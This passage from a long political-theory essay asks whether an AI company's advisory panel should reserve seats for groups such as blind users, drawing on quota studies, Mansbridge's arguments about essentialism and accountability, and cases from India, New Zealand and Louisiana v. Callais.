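Gender quotas have given researchers many chances to test whether reserving places lowers quality. The most favorable result comes from Sweden, where the Social Democratic Party ordered its local branches in 1993 to alternate men and women on their candidate lists. At the next election, women's average share of the party's council seats rose by about 10 percentage points. In *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*, Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017) tracked competence among politicians in all 290 municipalities from 1982 to 2014. They compared each politician's income with that of people of the same age, education, occupation and location, and counted those above their party's median on this measure as competent. Among men, the measure was strongly related to cognitive and leadership scores from the military draft.

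The quota changed some branches far more than others, because some already had many women. Where it raised the share of women by an extra 10 points, the share of men who were competent rose by an extra 4.4 points, from a starting average of about 50 percent. Women's competence didn't change significantly. The quality of politicians in two rival parties in the same municipalities didn't either, so local conditions are unlikely to explain the result. Besley and colleagues think the quota helped push out mediocre male leaders, who had protected their own positions by choosing mediocre followers. The effect had almost disappeared by the 2006 election.

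So the quota did not bring in less competent women, which its critics had feared. The improvement among men is less relevant to an AI panel, because a panel has no party leaders to push out. Income is also a doubtful measure of ability for some of the people the panel lacks. For example, a packer who can describe exactly how a scheduling system goes wrong may earn the same as every other packer.

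In Italy's 1994 parliamentary election, a quota law required parties to alternate men and women on the lists that filled a quarter of the seats in the lower house. Single-member districts filled the rest without a quota. Weeks and Baldez (2015), in *Quotas and qualifications*, compared the 50 women who won seats from the lists with the 42 who won districts, and with the men. They could not compare women before and after the quota, because Italy had changed its whole electoral system at the same time.

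The women from the lists had about as much education as other members and had earned about as much before entering parliament. They were 22 percentage points less likely to have held national office, which is unsurprising given that women held only 8 percent of the seats in the previous parliament. Their absentee rate was about 7 points lower than that of otherwise similar legislators, though this estimate is imprecise. Weeks and Baldez also report that they were 5 points more likely to have local government experience, but the margin of error runs from 18 points less likely to 28 points more, so this doesn't show an advantage.

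Among members who ran again in 1996, the women from the lists were 43 percentage points less likely to win. After the Constitutional Court struck down the quota in 1995, party leaders had put women far down the lists, where they had little chance. Weeks and Baldez therefore blame discrimination by the parties rather than poor performance by the women.

Larger studies have found no decline either. *Gender Quota Adoption and the Qualifications of Parliamentarians* (Aldrich and Daniel, 2023) used data on 6,288 members of the European Parliament from 28 countries between 1979 and 2019. Women in delegations with quotas were as well educated as women in delegations without them, and men in delegations with quotas were more likely to have a degree than men in delegations without them. *Can Gender Quotas in Candidate Lists Empower Women?* (Bagues and Campa, 2020) compared Spanish towns just above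 and just below the population threshold for a quota. It found no significant change in several measures of politicians' quality, but the quota raised women's share of council seats by only about 4 percentage points, which left little room for quality to change.

Most of these studies measured the qualifications politicians brought to office. Afridi, Iversen and Sharan, in *Women Political Leaders, Corruption and Learning*, measured performance in office and found a decline. India reserves a third of village council headships for women and chooses the villages at random. Their study covered how councils in Andhra Pradesh ran a national program that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. In a survey of 1,500 households, those in reserved villages were almost 8 percentage points more likely to say that someone had asked them for a bribe for a job card, which should have been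 free. Their rate was about 50% higher than the rate in other villages.

In official audits from 2006 to 2010, auditors at first recorded more cases of late or missing wages, and of wages paid in the wrong person's name, in reserved villages. The difference disappeared after the first year, and stayed away for the rest of the women's terms. The women began with less schooling and political experience than the men. Those with experience seemed to do better, but they were not chosen at random, so experience may not be the reason. Auditors were also more likely to blame senior local officials for irregularities in the reserved villages, which suggests that officials had taken advantage of newcomers. The evidence from India is mixed, however. Afridi and colleagues cite a study in West Bengal that found fewer bribes in reserved villages, and another that found public programs there did worse at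 reaching disadvantaged households.

The randomized villages are the best evidence on how Mansbridge's reply can fail. Exclusion had left many women without experience the job required, and they acquired it within about a year. A citizens' jury that meets for three weekends doesn't give its members that long to learn. On the AI panel, the company's staff could take advantage of a newcomer much as the Indian officials apparently did, for instance by telling her that a change she wants is technically impossible.

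### What members of an AI panel need to know

Suppose the panel has to decide whether the model should tell a blind user that a stranger looks annoyed. Members need some technical understanding, such as how often the model misreads faces and whether it can indicate uncertainty. They need moral judgment to weigh the stranger's privacy against the user's wish to know what sighted people can see. Someone on the panel also has to know what a blind person would do with the information, since she might apologize to a man who was only squinting.

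Members can probably learn most of the technical material they need in a few days of briefing. They don't have to know how to train a model, and the lawyers and ethicists would need many of the same explanations. The Belgian citizens' panel learned enough in three weekends to dispute how the EU classed deepfakes, though its speakers may have prompted the objection. The case suggests that people can learn facts quickly, but also that whoever briefs them can influence their conclusions. An independent technical adviser would help all members, whether blind users or law professors, check what the company's staff tell them.

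It is less clear that briefing improves moral judgment. An ethicist can explain the arguments about privacy in an afternoon, which would help a member who had overlooked one. But participants in the kidney experiments wavered on hard cases even though they had all the facts about the patients. Guided reflection and group discussion can change people's opinions, though not necessarily for the better. If training in moral argument doesn't settle such questions, the company has little reason to think it loses moral judgment by giving an ethicist's seat to a believer.

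Knowledge of how a system affects someone's life is the hardest kind to teach quickly. The non-Black doctors in Oakland did not catch up with their Black colleagues over several Saturdays of seeing patients. A sighted engineer who spent a day blindfolded with the model would mostly learn what a first day of blindness is like. So the company could probably teach a blind member what the lawyers know about the model sooner than it could teach the lawyers what she knows about relying on it.

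Even Pennock's example is weaker here than in a legislature. Psychologists once used "moron" as a clinical term for people with mild intellectual disabilities. Such a person might ask the model to explain a hospital letter, and would judge better than most professors whether the explanation was clear. They might need more time in meetings and someone to help them prepare. They might have little to add on other questions, such as how to test whether the model follows its rules, but the same is true of many people without intellectual disabilities.

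### Loyalty and forgiveness

An able representative can still neglect the people they resemble. Mansbridge warns that a shared background can lull voters into thinking someone is serving their interests when nobody is. One Black member of Congress told Carol Swain that Black voters' "shameless loyalty to their incumbents" was both an advantage and a disadvantage of representing them. "You don't have any vigilance about your performance", the member said.

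Race may not be the only reason for this loyalty. Swain observed that Black representatives from historically Black districts were almost certain of re-election once they had won their party's primary. Voters who strongly prefer one party can hardly punish its candidate in a general election, whatever the candidate's race. The interview does show that at least one representative noticed how little voters checked on him or her and considered this a problem.

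Mansbridge replies that the danger should shrink as more members of the group compete for office, because voters can then compare them. She sees signs of this in how the Congressional Black Caucus and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, opposed Clarence Thomas's appointment to the Supreme Court. Many women's groups also decided not to support every woman who ran. But these organizations had staff who followed politics closely, and ordinary voters may be slower to reject a member of their own group.

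Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing or Reinforcing In-Group Preferences?*, tested how voters in Benin use information about a representative's record. Before the 2015 legislative elections, they showed people in randomly chosen villages a video about their current legislator's work, including attendance at sessions and committees. They then compared election results and survey answers with those from villages that had not received the video. A total of 3,419 people answered surveys both before and after the election.

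Purohit reports in *Examining Ethnicity-Based Voting Under High & Low Information Settings in Benin* that good news about a legislator increased support only among voters of the same ethnic group, and bad news reduced it only among voters of other groups. People were also less likely to learn and remember bad news about a legislator from their own group. Telling people more about how their representative performs may therefore do little to improve accountability among the group the representative is supposed to serve. But Mansbridge's reply still mostly holds, because when two candidates come from the same group, loyalty to the group gives voters no reason to prefer the one who did badly.

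Not every group forgives its own members. Earlier research suggested that women hold women politicians to higher standards. In *Corruption, Accountability, and Gender*, Eggers, Vivyan and Wagner asked British voters to choose between an imaginary incumbent, either male or female and either corrupt or honest, and another candidate. Overall, voters did not punish corrupt women significantly more than corrupt men. Ethnic parties and patronage may make loyalty stronger in Benin than it would be among blind users of an AI model. Those users might be quick to complain about a blind member who served them badly.

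The makeup of a whole body can also make people less wary of its decisions. *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo 2018) describes a study in which a representative sample of Americans read an invented newspaper article about an eight-member legislative committee reviewing sexual harassment policies. According to the abstract of the full study, *All Male Panels?*, women's equal presence led people to see even decisions against women's interests as more legitimate.

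This kind of approval weakens only slightly when people know that a quota put the women there. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo ran similar experiments with more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies for *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*. The Electoral Reform Society's *Voters prefer decisions made by panels balanced between men and women* reports that people thought a gender-balanced council elected under a quota was slightly less fair than one balanced without a quota, but much fairer than an all-male council.

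That is good news for supporters of quotas, and women's presence may be a sensible clue when people know little else about a decision. But on the AI panel, the public might think better of the company's decisions because a blind member was included, even if the company rejected everything she proposed. The company would then have a reason to appoint her but much less reason to listen to her.

### Advisers whom nobody can vote out

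Voters in a safe district can replace their representative in a primary, but blind users can't replace the blind member of the AI panel. The company appointed her, and only the company can dismiss her or decline to renew her term. If she wants to stay, she has more reason to please its staff than to please other blind people. Members chosen by lottery are less influenced by the company, but the people they resemble didn't choose them and can't remove them either. Mansbridge's remedy for unquestioning loyalty is competition among candidates, which can't work here unless blind users or their organizations get some say over who holds the seat.

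The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks this lack of accountability is part of why such panels appeal to AI companies. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he draws on Pitkin, who compared descriptive representation to a map, which gives information about a country but doesn't act for it. On this view, a representative body only has to be accurate, so nobody has to authorize it or hold it to account, and it can represent people well whatever the powerful do with its findings.

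Farrell argues that this idea comes naturally to software engineers, who spend much of their time building simplified but usable models of complicated things. They see a panel that resembles the public as another such model, and making it more accurate as a technical problem they know how to work on. Companies with more selfish motives can like the same panels because they can hand over awkward, unprofitable questions, such as how an AI model should treat disputed opinions, and gain some democratic approval for the answers. The companies still control when to release new AI models and who gets the money. They can ignore any conclusion they find inconvenient, and if the public dislikes one, the panel has probably dissolved before anyone can object.

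Farrell calls this explanation highly speculative and stresses that many people who work on AI and democracy are sincere. The argument about motives is hard to test, since a company that wanted good advice and one that wanted good publicity might set up the same panel. The argument about accountability doesn't depend on motives. It holds for Farrell's example, OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic decision-making, because OpenAI said the results would not be binding for the time being.

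Part of this criticism doesn't apply to reserved seats. The blind member's main value lies in noticing problems and arguing about them, and nobody expects her to reflect any population accurately. She could also stay on the panel long enough for people to complain to her. But she is no more accountable than a juror, and because blind users may assume that she is looking after them, they may watch the company less closely than before.

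A partial answer is that people who can't be removed can still be required to explain themselves. Andhra Pradesh required something like this of the officials who ran its work program. Audit teams from outside each village checked the records by visiting workers and building sites. They presented their findings at a public hearing, where accused officials could defend themselves and responsibility for each violation was decided. Some of these officials were appointed bureaucrats, so villagers couldn't vote them out. Afridi and colleagues used the audits to measure corruption, so their results don't show whether the hearings deterred it.

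The company could require something similar of its panel members. Suppose the blind member advises against letting the model guess strangers' moods. The company could publish her advice and her reasons, and she could meet blind users twice a year to answer questions. A user who relies on the guesses at work could ask whether she had considered people like him. She might have a good answer, or she might realize she had thought only of her own life. Jurors drawn by lottery would find such meetings harder, since they serve briefly and may want to stay anonymous. But they could explain their reasoning in a joint report before they disband.

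Having to explain a decision still holds a member less accountable than an election would. A member who gives a poor answer may lose only her reputation, and the results from Benin suggest that some of her own group would forget the answer. It would help to let outsiders question her too, including sighted people whose faces the model describes. The company should also have to say in writing which advice it rejected and why. Otherwise the member could spend both meetings defending a rule she had argued against.

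## Does selecting members by group assume that each group thinks alike?

If the AI company advertises a seat for "a blind person", it seems to assume that any blind person could fill it. The applicants might include a retired judge who lost his sight last year and a woman, blind from birth, who has never had a paid job. They could easily disagree about how the model should describe a stranger's face. Mansbridge considers the greatest drawback of selective descriptive representation to be essentialism, the assumption that a group's members share a nature that no outsider can have.

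### What "only women can represent women" implies

Mansbridge quotes a writer who claimed in 1983 that "it is impossible for men to represent women". A group of Frenchwomen had said much the same in 1789. The claim has two implications that its supporters may not want. If being a woman qualifies someone to represent women, any woman can represent all women, whatever her politics, race or income. If nobody can represent a group they don't belong to, women can't represent men, and a woman running for office would have no good answer to a man who refused to vote for her because of her sex.

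The second implication could make the blind member of the AI panel less useful. The lawyers would speak on every question, but her colleagues might consult her about blindness and ignore her when they discussed the bullied teenager, even if she had raised three teenagers herself.

Mansbridge argues that assuming a group's members share a common nature harms some of them, because people then overlook disagreements and let the interests of dominant members pass for everyone's. Feminist organizations that appealed to "sisterhood" mostly described the concerns of white middle-class women. Some Black feminist writers who objected to this then portrayed Black women as having a single "Afrocentric standpoint". Mansbridge thinks nobody can entirely avoid this habit of generalizing, because people think in simple categories. The word "table" brings to mind something brown with four legs, although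 many tables look different. Markers such as skin color make the habit worse, since they encourage people to see a common history as common biology. She recommends making room for dissent within organizations and writing in plurals, which would mean asking about blind users' views rather than "the blind perspective".

Mansbridge also worries that institutions that encourage people to see themselves as members of a subgroup may weaken the ties within a nation, party or movement. She thinks the danger depends on the details. The American Psychological Association seemed to break up into separate associations after its sections gained power, while the American Political Science Association seemed to become livelier after its sections gained a larger say. In 1999 she knew of no comparative research explaining when strong subordinate bodies weaken the larger one. Two reserved seats on an advisory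 panel are unlikely to divide a country, but they could divide the panel if the blind member and the believer each felt obliged to win something for their own group.

### The people who reach the room

A group's seats usually go to its better-off members. In his essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recalls a journalist who offered him a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. She was thinking of people in poor neighborhoods, and he hadn't grown up in one either. His parents had entered the United States under rules that favored skilled workers, and the advantages that followed helped him become a professor. He writes that if he had grown up in a poor neighborhood, he and the journalist probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

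Táíwò argues that schools, employers and immigration laws filter who gets into the rooms where decisions are made, so the people who get in differ systematically from the people they are asked to speak for. When the others in the room defer to them, the result is what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. Deference also gives the others an excuse to avoid responsibility. If the engineers accept whatever the blind member says about descriptions of faces, they can blame her when blind users complain.

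He accepts that the person in the room may well know more than anyone else there, so his argument is more an objection to deferring to the blind member than to appointing her. Mansbridge's case rests on deliberation, in which colleagues can ask the blind member why she dislikes guesses about strangers' moods and whether other blind people agree. But she can't tell them what she doesn't know. A blind executive whose assistant reads his mail, for example, may never have relied on the model to read an eviction notice.

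Suzanne Dovi's *Preferable descriptive representatives* (2002) proposes a criterion for choosing among a group's members, though some theorists had claimed that nobody could, or should, set such criteria. Dovi argues that a preferable representative of a historically disadvantaged group has strong mutual relationships with its dispossessed subgroups. For the blind seat, those subgroups might include blind people who are unemployed or live in institutions. The executive might care about them deeply, but the relationship would hardly be mutual if none of them had heard of him. Someone who runs a helpline for blind people could be a better choice, even if she had a comfortable income. The company could check by asking some callers whether they trusted her.

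This places a burden on the blind member that the lawyers don't face. The company could reduce the unfairness by asking all ten members whom they keep in touch with outside their own profession. A harder problem is that dispossessed subgroups also have leaders and better-off members, so the same difficulty can recur on a smaller scale. Dovi's criterion makes it less likely that the seat will go to someone who knows only the most fortunate blind people, but it can't guarantee that the poorest have a say.

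### Women's seats and caste in India

Reserving a seat for one group can also change how often other groups win. Lee and Karekurve-Ramachandra (2019), in *Competing Inequalities?*, argue that the effect depends on who is able and willing to run. Suppose 80 men and 20 women could mount a serious campaign, each with an equal chance of winning. If 32 of the men and four of the women belong to lower castes, reserving the seat for a woman would reduce the chance of a lower-caste winner from 36 to 20 percent. If 12 of the women belonged to lower castes instead, it would raise the chance from 44 to 60 percent.

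Lee and Karekurve-Ramachandra tested the idea in Delhi's local elections, where the authorities reserve some seats for women at random and set aside very few by caste. The winners' castes weren't in public data, so the researchers estimated nearly all of them through fieldwork. Seats reserved for women were 8.7 percentage points more likely to go to someone from a caste with less traditional views about women. Upper-caste Hindus gained seats, and the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes, lost them. The winners of reserved seats were no richer or better educated than other winners. The researchers found little evidence that parties or voters had discriminated, and they suspect that attitudes within some castes discouraged women from running. The true effect may be larger, because men who couldn't run sometimes put forward women as stand-ins, apparently more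 often in the lower castes.

In rural India the effect was the opposite. Cassan and Vandewalle (2021), in *Identities and public policies*, studied 270 elections for village council president in 168 villages. High-caste candidates won 55 percent of the presidencies open to everyone and 31 percent of those reserved for women. After adjusting for district and election term, they found that reserving the post for a woman cut the chance of a high-caste president by 20 percentage points. High-caste families tend to restrict women's movements outside the home more than lower-caste families do, so few high-caste women ran. Public works moved closer to the preferences of lower-caste villagers as well as those of women.

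Both places chose which seats to reserve at random, so the opposite results probably reflect real differences in which women could run. The AI company therefore can't tell how a seat for one group will affect another without looking at who applies. If most of the blind applicants are university graduates, the panel could lose its only working-class member by reserving a seat for a blind person, but if the company advertised through job centers, the panel might gain a second working-class member.

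A group can also lose allies when a seat is reserved for it. Mansbridge's example is American electoral districts drawn to have Black majorities. These districts may elect a few more Black representatives, but drawing them takes Black voters out of neighboring districts where they had helped elect white Democrats who supported many of their interests. When the two parties are almost tied in the legislature, she thinks the loss probably outweighs the gain. The AI panel has no districts, but a sighted ethicist who used to speak up about accessibility might lose a seat to the blind member, or might stay and leave the subject to her.

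### Left-handers, redheads and three questions

An AI model affects so many parts of life that Mansbridge's test for left-handers and redheads, whether their perspective bears on the decision, could still leave the company with fifty groups and ten seats. She also suggests three screening questions, which are more selective:

1. What features of the existing selection process give the group fewer members than it would have by chance?
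2. Do the group's members consider themselves able to represent themselves adequately?
3. Is there evidence that dominant groups ever intentionally made it difficult or illegal for them to do so?

Mansbridge considers a group a good candidate for selective representation if the process does hold it back and the answers to the other two questions are yes. Left-handers fail on the first question, since several recent American presidents were left-handed. Teachers once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, but nobody kept left-handers out of office. Women in most countries pass all three, because the law used to deny them the vote. A group can also pass the third question without such a law. Mansbridge notes that discrimination against gay men and lesbians was so deep that nobody needed to forbid them to take part in politics.

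Blind people probably pass too, if the company's professional contacts include few of them, because schools and employers have a long record of turning disabled people away. "A devout religious believer" is too broad a category to pass or fail, because Britain once barred Catholics and Jews from Parliament but not members of the Church of England.

People attached to chatbots, such as the widower who talks to the model every evening, would fail the third question even though they may be too embarrassed to speak openly and may not yet know what they want. They have no history of exclusion, because such chatbots have existed for only a few years. Mansbridge explains that historical discrimination usually lies behind all of her four conditions except uncrystallized interests. Her third question concerns society's responsibility for past wrongs, so it suits claims based on distrust much better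 than claims based on interests nobody has worked out. The company could reasonably leave the question out when a seat is meant to represent such interests.

Mansbridge thinks these considerations are almost irrelevant when a treaty gives an Indigenous people the right to its own representatives. Looking back in 2023, Mansbridge agreed that the treaty should prevail in such cases, provided it doesn't abrogate human rights. The seats are owed because the treaty promised them, so granting them doesn't require assuming that the people who hold the right think alike.

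### How many members a group needs

Even a well-chosen group needs more than one seat. Mansbridge gives four reasons for this, the most important being that groups disagree internally, which she illustrates with two Black members of Congress. William Gray chaired the House Budget Committee and did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget. George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasir Arafat. In her view, having both men in Congress represented African Americans far more richly than having only one of them.

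Suppose 70 percent of blind users want the model to guess strangers' moods and 30 percent don't. One blind member can hold only one of these opinions. Two blind members chosen at random have a 42 percent chance of holding different opinions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and it takes seven to raise the chance of including both above 90 percent. A panel of ten can't give seven seats to every group.

If the company already knows about the disagreement, it can appoint one person from each side. But Mansbridge argues that nobody can predict every issue that will come up, and two people who disagree about moods may agree about scars. She also would not give a seat to views that are useless or harmful to everyone.

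Adding a second blind member would also be the most direct remedy for essentialism. Engineers who watch two blind people argue about mood guesses would find it hard to believe that all blind people share one perspective. On a small panel, though, the second blind member would have to take someone else's seat, perhaps the believer's.

### Which characteristics people value in a citizens' assembly

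Organizers of citizens' assemblies face the same choice when they decide which characteristics to balance. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked people in the UK which of two imaginary candidates would represent them better in an assembly. The candidates' gender, age group, ethnicity, disability status, education, region and type of area varied at random. The 1,151 people in the first survey also saw each candidate's political party if the assembly covered general issues, or their level of concern about climate change if it covered only climate change. The 576 people in the second survey judged candidates for a climate assembly and saw both party and level of concern.

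A different party put people off more than any demographic difference did. In the climate assembly, concern about the climate mattered most when party wasn't shown, and came second to party when both were shown. Age and region generally came next, while disability status had one of the smaller effects. Politics outweighed background even though the instructions had asked people to choose someone with "a similar background, experiences and concerns". One participant said they cared only whether a representative agreed with them, and complained about matching people by background: "You end up stereotyping to try and get that result, which is grim."

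Some people did care about resemblance. For a general assembly, people aged 16 to 29 were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate from a different age group than one from their own. Women were about 12 points less likely to choose a man than a woman, and men were about 5 points less likely to choose a woman than a man. About three-quarters of the participants weren't disabled, so the small effect of disability mostly reflects whether non-disabled people minded having a disabled representative. It doesn't show that disabled people are indifferent to having one. The survey also measured who people felt would represent them, and they may not have picked the member who notices what everyone else missed.

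Kalayci and colleagues also tested whether balancing a panel's demographics would balance its opinions. They treated the 1,151 participants as a small population and drew 250 panels of 40 using each of several methods. With purely random draws, an average of nearly four of the 40 members would have had to change their level of climate concern for the panel to match the population. Quotas for all seven demographic characteristics did not change that number, and adding quotas for party barely reduced it. Quotas for climate concern itself lowered it to about 1.4.

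This is good evidence that a panel with the right mix of groups will not automatically have the right mix of opinions. It also strengthens the case for asking the AI panel's applicants directly about their views, since demographics tend to be poor predictors of what people want from AI.

### Cultural groups as targets for training

Essentialism could do more damage inside an AI model than on a panel. To make models represent cultural groups more accurately, many researchers collect survey answers or ratings from a group's members, train the model to reproduce them, and measure how closely it does. Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that this approach can make a group look more fixed and united than it is. A culture has no clear boundary, and its members argue about what belongs to it. Someone therefore has to decide whether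 to average their conflicting answers, give some people's answers more weight, or train several versions of the model. Each choice favors some members' account of the group over others'.

Suppose a woman asks the model whether her religion allows her to leave her husband. If the company has trained the model to match the answers of her faith's clergy, it may tell her no, although many women in her congregation would have said yes. Engelmann and Susser warn that such training targets may encourage people to conform to how powerful members portray their group. A more representative survey wouldn't necessarily help her. In the usual training method, people compare pairs of replies and the company combines their judgments into one score, so the views of a minority within the faith can still be lost in the average.

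Engelmann and Susser also argue that accuracy is not enough. Searches for pictures of doctors once returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women, which roughly matched the American workforce but may have reinforced women's lower status. Drawing on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, they propose asking whether a depiction helps or hinders people in taking part in society as equals, including within their own group. That test would count against giving the woman only the clergy's answer. But there is no formula for applying it, and people would have to settle each case through public argument. Engelmann and Susser accept that an inaccurate depiction of a group can still be a useful warning sign, and that involving the group's members can bring disagreements into the open.

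Colleagues can ask a religious member of a panel what others in her congregation think, and she can describe their disagreements, which a training target cannot do. The company could then have the model describe the main positions within the faith rather than choose one. If it instead trains the model on her own answer as though that were what believers want, the company loses that information, and her opinion will reach far more people than a legislator's speech would.

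### Whether the public hears the reason

Mansbridge answers the charge of essentialism mainly by arguing that groups can qualify for seats because of their history and circumstances. The company can justify a seat for blind people by pointing out that designers have ignored their complaints, that nobody has worked out how a model should describe faces to them, and that few of them would reach the panel through its usual contacts. It can make this case without claiming that blind people share an outlook, and sighted people in the same position would have the same claim to a seat. The defense also implies that such seats need not be permanent, because circumstances change.

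This argument mostly works. It still assumes that a group's members have something in common, since otherwise one member's experience would reveal nothing about anyone else's. But the common experience can be narrow. In 2023 Mansbridge gave the example of legislators who smoke, who may be more opposed to cigarette taxes and so represent other smokers. Hardly anyone thinks smokers share an essential nature. Reserving a seat for "someone who relies on the model to read their mail" would require only the same modest assumption, and that phrase describes what the company needs better than "a blind person" does. *Descriptive Presentation* similarly criticizes research on representation for focusing on visible characteristics instead of shared experiences.

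But most of the public will never read the company's reasons and may see only the label on the seat. We have only indirect evidence about what people infer from such labels. *Gender, Race, Ethnicity, and the Racialization of Attitudes Toward Descriptive Representation* found that Americans' opinions about having more women in office are now tied to their attitudes toward race. Perhaps people see every such proposal as a favor to marginalized groups in general, which would mean they respond to the label. Or perhaps those who believe that society treats some groups unfairly support more seats for all of those groups, in which case they may be responding to the reason.

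*Do Voters Prefer Just Any Descriptive Representative?* (2020) proposes that voters use a candidate's race as a clue to how well that candidate fits the group's norms of identity. If so, some voters hold essentialist expectations whatever reason a party gives for its choice of candidate. The British surveys are more encouraging, because participants gave more weight to party and climate concern than to demographic labels, even with no explanation of why any group might need a seat. They evidently didn't think these labels settled what a person believed.

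Over time, people may also forget why a group was given a seat. Citing Weeks's research, Mansbridge reports that people can come to consider legal gender quotas for parties "natural". This may only mean that people have got used to the quotas, but it could also mean that they now think women by nature need women to speak for them, which is the belief Mansbridge wanted to avoid.

None of these studies explained a seat to some people and withheld the explanation from others. The company could run that experiment cheaply. It could tell one random sample only that the panel has a seat for a blind person, and tell another sample why as well. Then it could ask both whether blind users mostly agree with one another, and whether a sighted member could ever speak for them. If both samples gave the same answers, explaining the seat better would do little to discourage stereotypes, and the company might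 do more by appointing two blind members and publishing their disagreements.

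## When should seats reserved for a group end?

A group that gets a seat because of its circumstances has a weaker claim to it once those circumstances change. Mansbridge agrees that the need for special steps to include a group will disappear when reform and social change have removed the barriers that kept it out. Suppose in ten years blind users complain freely to the AI company's sighted staff, and disability organizations have published detailed positions on how a model should describe a stranger's face. The lawyer on the panel could then look up most of what a blind member would say.

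Either distrust or unformed interests can justify a seat, so this part of the argument holds until both have faded. They may fade at very different speeds. An organization could publish a position on face descriptions within a year, while people designers have ignored for decades may take much longer to speak openly. Progress may also depend on keeping the seat. Mansbridge credits women in office with getting candidates to take positions on childcare, and if those women left, the issue might drop off the agenda again.

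### From constitutional quotas to training for candidates

Because the benefits of descriptive representation vary so much with circumstances, Mansbridge advises making any arrangement for it easy to change. She ranks the options from least to most fluid:

1. Quotas in a country's constitution
2. Quotas in ordinary law
3. Quotas in a party's constitution
4. Electoral districts in which a minority group forms the majority
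5. Quotas that a party adopts by an ordinary decision
6. Proportional representation or cumulative voting
7. Help for candidates, such as training, funding, search committees and child care

Under cumulative voting, each voter has several votes and may give them all to one candidate. Women could concentrate their votes on a woman at one election and spread them at the next, without anyone having to repeal a quota. But parties can limit voters' options by running too few candidates. In Illinois, which used cumulative voting until 1982, the two main parties often ran only three candidates between them for a district's three seats, which left voters with no choice.

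In 1999 Mansbridge considered permanent quotas relatively undesirable because they are static and encourage essentialism. She preferred the options in the lower half of the list, though she expected help for candidates to work more slowly. By 2023 she was "far more sanguine" about some quotas, at least outside the United States. Weeks's research had persuaded her that campaigns to impose quotas on parties by law draw attention to women's issues, and that the quotas bring more women into leadership and have their largest effects on the political right and on unsettled issues such as parental leave. She had also become very pessimistic about the alternative. She knew of no law school that had even considered scholarships to train graduates from historically excluded groups to run for office.

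Her change of mind mostly concerns gender. Legal quotas for other disadvantaged groups would be much harder to pass, so she still thinks more fluid methods may suit them better. Strong expectations within a party can sometimes make quotas unnecessary. In 2020, 57 percent of Democrats in the US House were white, compared with 64 percent of the population. But she expects such norms to work only when they also help a party win elections.

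The reserved seats on the AI panel would be about as fluid as a party's own decision, since the company could abolish them at any meeting. It could quickly remove the seat for blind users if they no longer needed it, or if the blind member had become a nuisance. The ranking measures how easily an arrangement can be changed, but who can change it matters just as much.

### Temporary seats in India and New Zealand

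India's constitution, which took effect in 1950, reserved seats in the national and state legislatures for two historically disadvantaged groups, the Scheduled Castes (once called "untouchables") and the Scheduled Tribes. The reservation was to last ten years. Parliament has extended it seven times, most recently to 2030, according to the legal database Indian Kanoon. The Scheduled Castes hold 84 of the 543 seats in the lower house.

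The government's reasons for extending the seats have hardly changed. In 2009 the minister proposing an extension told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the two groups had made considerable progress in the last 60 years. Ten years later another minister said they had made considerable progress in 70 years, but that the original reasons for the seats "have not yet ceased to exist", the Lokmat Times reports. Politicians probably did not want to look more closely, since the Scheduled Castes alone make up about 16 percent of the population. The courts have also been slow to intervene. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to Extended Reservations in the Lok Sabha and State Legislative Assemblies* describes a petition filed in 2000 against the extension to 60 years. It was listed for a hearing in November 2023, by which time Parliament had extended the seats twice more.

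In 1867, New Zealand created four parliamentary seats for Māori, its Indigenous people, for five years. Men needed property to vote, and legislators expected Māori, who held most of their land in common, to acquire individual titles and join the ordinary electorate. Parliament extended the seats in 1872 and made them indefinite in 1876. The number stayed at four for more than a century, although the Māori population would have justified far more even in 1867. The seats therefore limited Māori representation as well as guaranteeing it.

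In 1986 a royal commission recommended abolishing New Zealand's Māori seats if the country adopted proportional representation. Many Māori objected, and Parliament kept the seats. Since 1993 the number of seats has depended partly on how many Māori choose to register on a separate electoral roll. It had risen to seven by 2002 and was still seven for the 2026 election. Māori voters can now reduce the number by leaving the roll, which gives them, as well as the politicians who hold the seats, some control over the arrangement's future.

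### Seats promised by treaty

Mansbridge made an exception for seats that a treaty promises to an Indigenous people in response to the political scientists Lara Greaves and Jennifer Curtin, who argue that such seats do not depend on her conditions. She thinks their point is far stronger where settlers have treated Indigenous people unjustly. She would be very concerned if a dominant group claimed that only people of its own "blood" could represent it.

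A seat owed under a treaty therefore doesn't lapse when trust recovers, just as a debt doesn't lapse when the lender becomes rich. But a treaty's promises may be unclear. The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, does not mention seats in Parliament. Supporters of the Māori seats who rely on the treaty must argue that its guarantees of Māori authority and equal rights imply reserved seats.

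The AI company has signed no treaties, but it could make a similar promise. If an Indigenous people let it train the model on recordings of their language in return for a seat on the panel, it would owe them that seat even if everyone got along well. The review described below would not apply to that seat.

### Louisiana v. Callais

The US Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) concerned a district drawn to have a Black majority. Anyone may run in such a district, so it is not strictly a reserved seat. In Louisiana's 2022 map, one of the state's six US House districts had a Black majority. A federal judge found that the Voting Rights Act probably required a second, and the state drew one that stretched about 250 miles. Other voters then sued. On April 29, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the Act had not required the second district. The state therefore had no sufficient reason to use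 race in drawing it, so the map was unconstitutional.

The decision also changed what future plaintiffs must prove. Under the test the Court had used since 1986, they had to show that a minority group could form a majority in a reasonably drawn district, that its members tended to vote together, and that white voters usually defeated their candidates. They must now offer a map drawn without using race that meets all the state's legitimate goals, including its partisan ones. They must also show that party loyalty doesn't explain the racial divide in voting. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in her dissent that Black voters in these states mostly support Democrats, so a state can defend itself by saying its only aim was to win Republican seats. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) concludes that the ruling "significantly narrowed" the circumstances in which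 such challenges can succeed.

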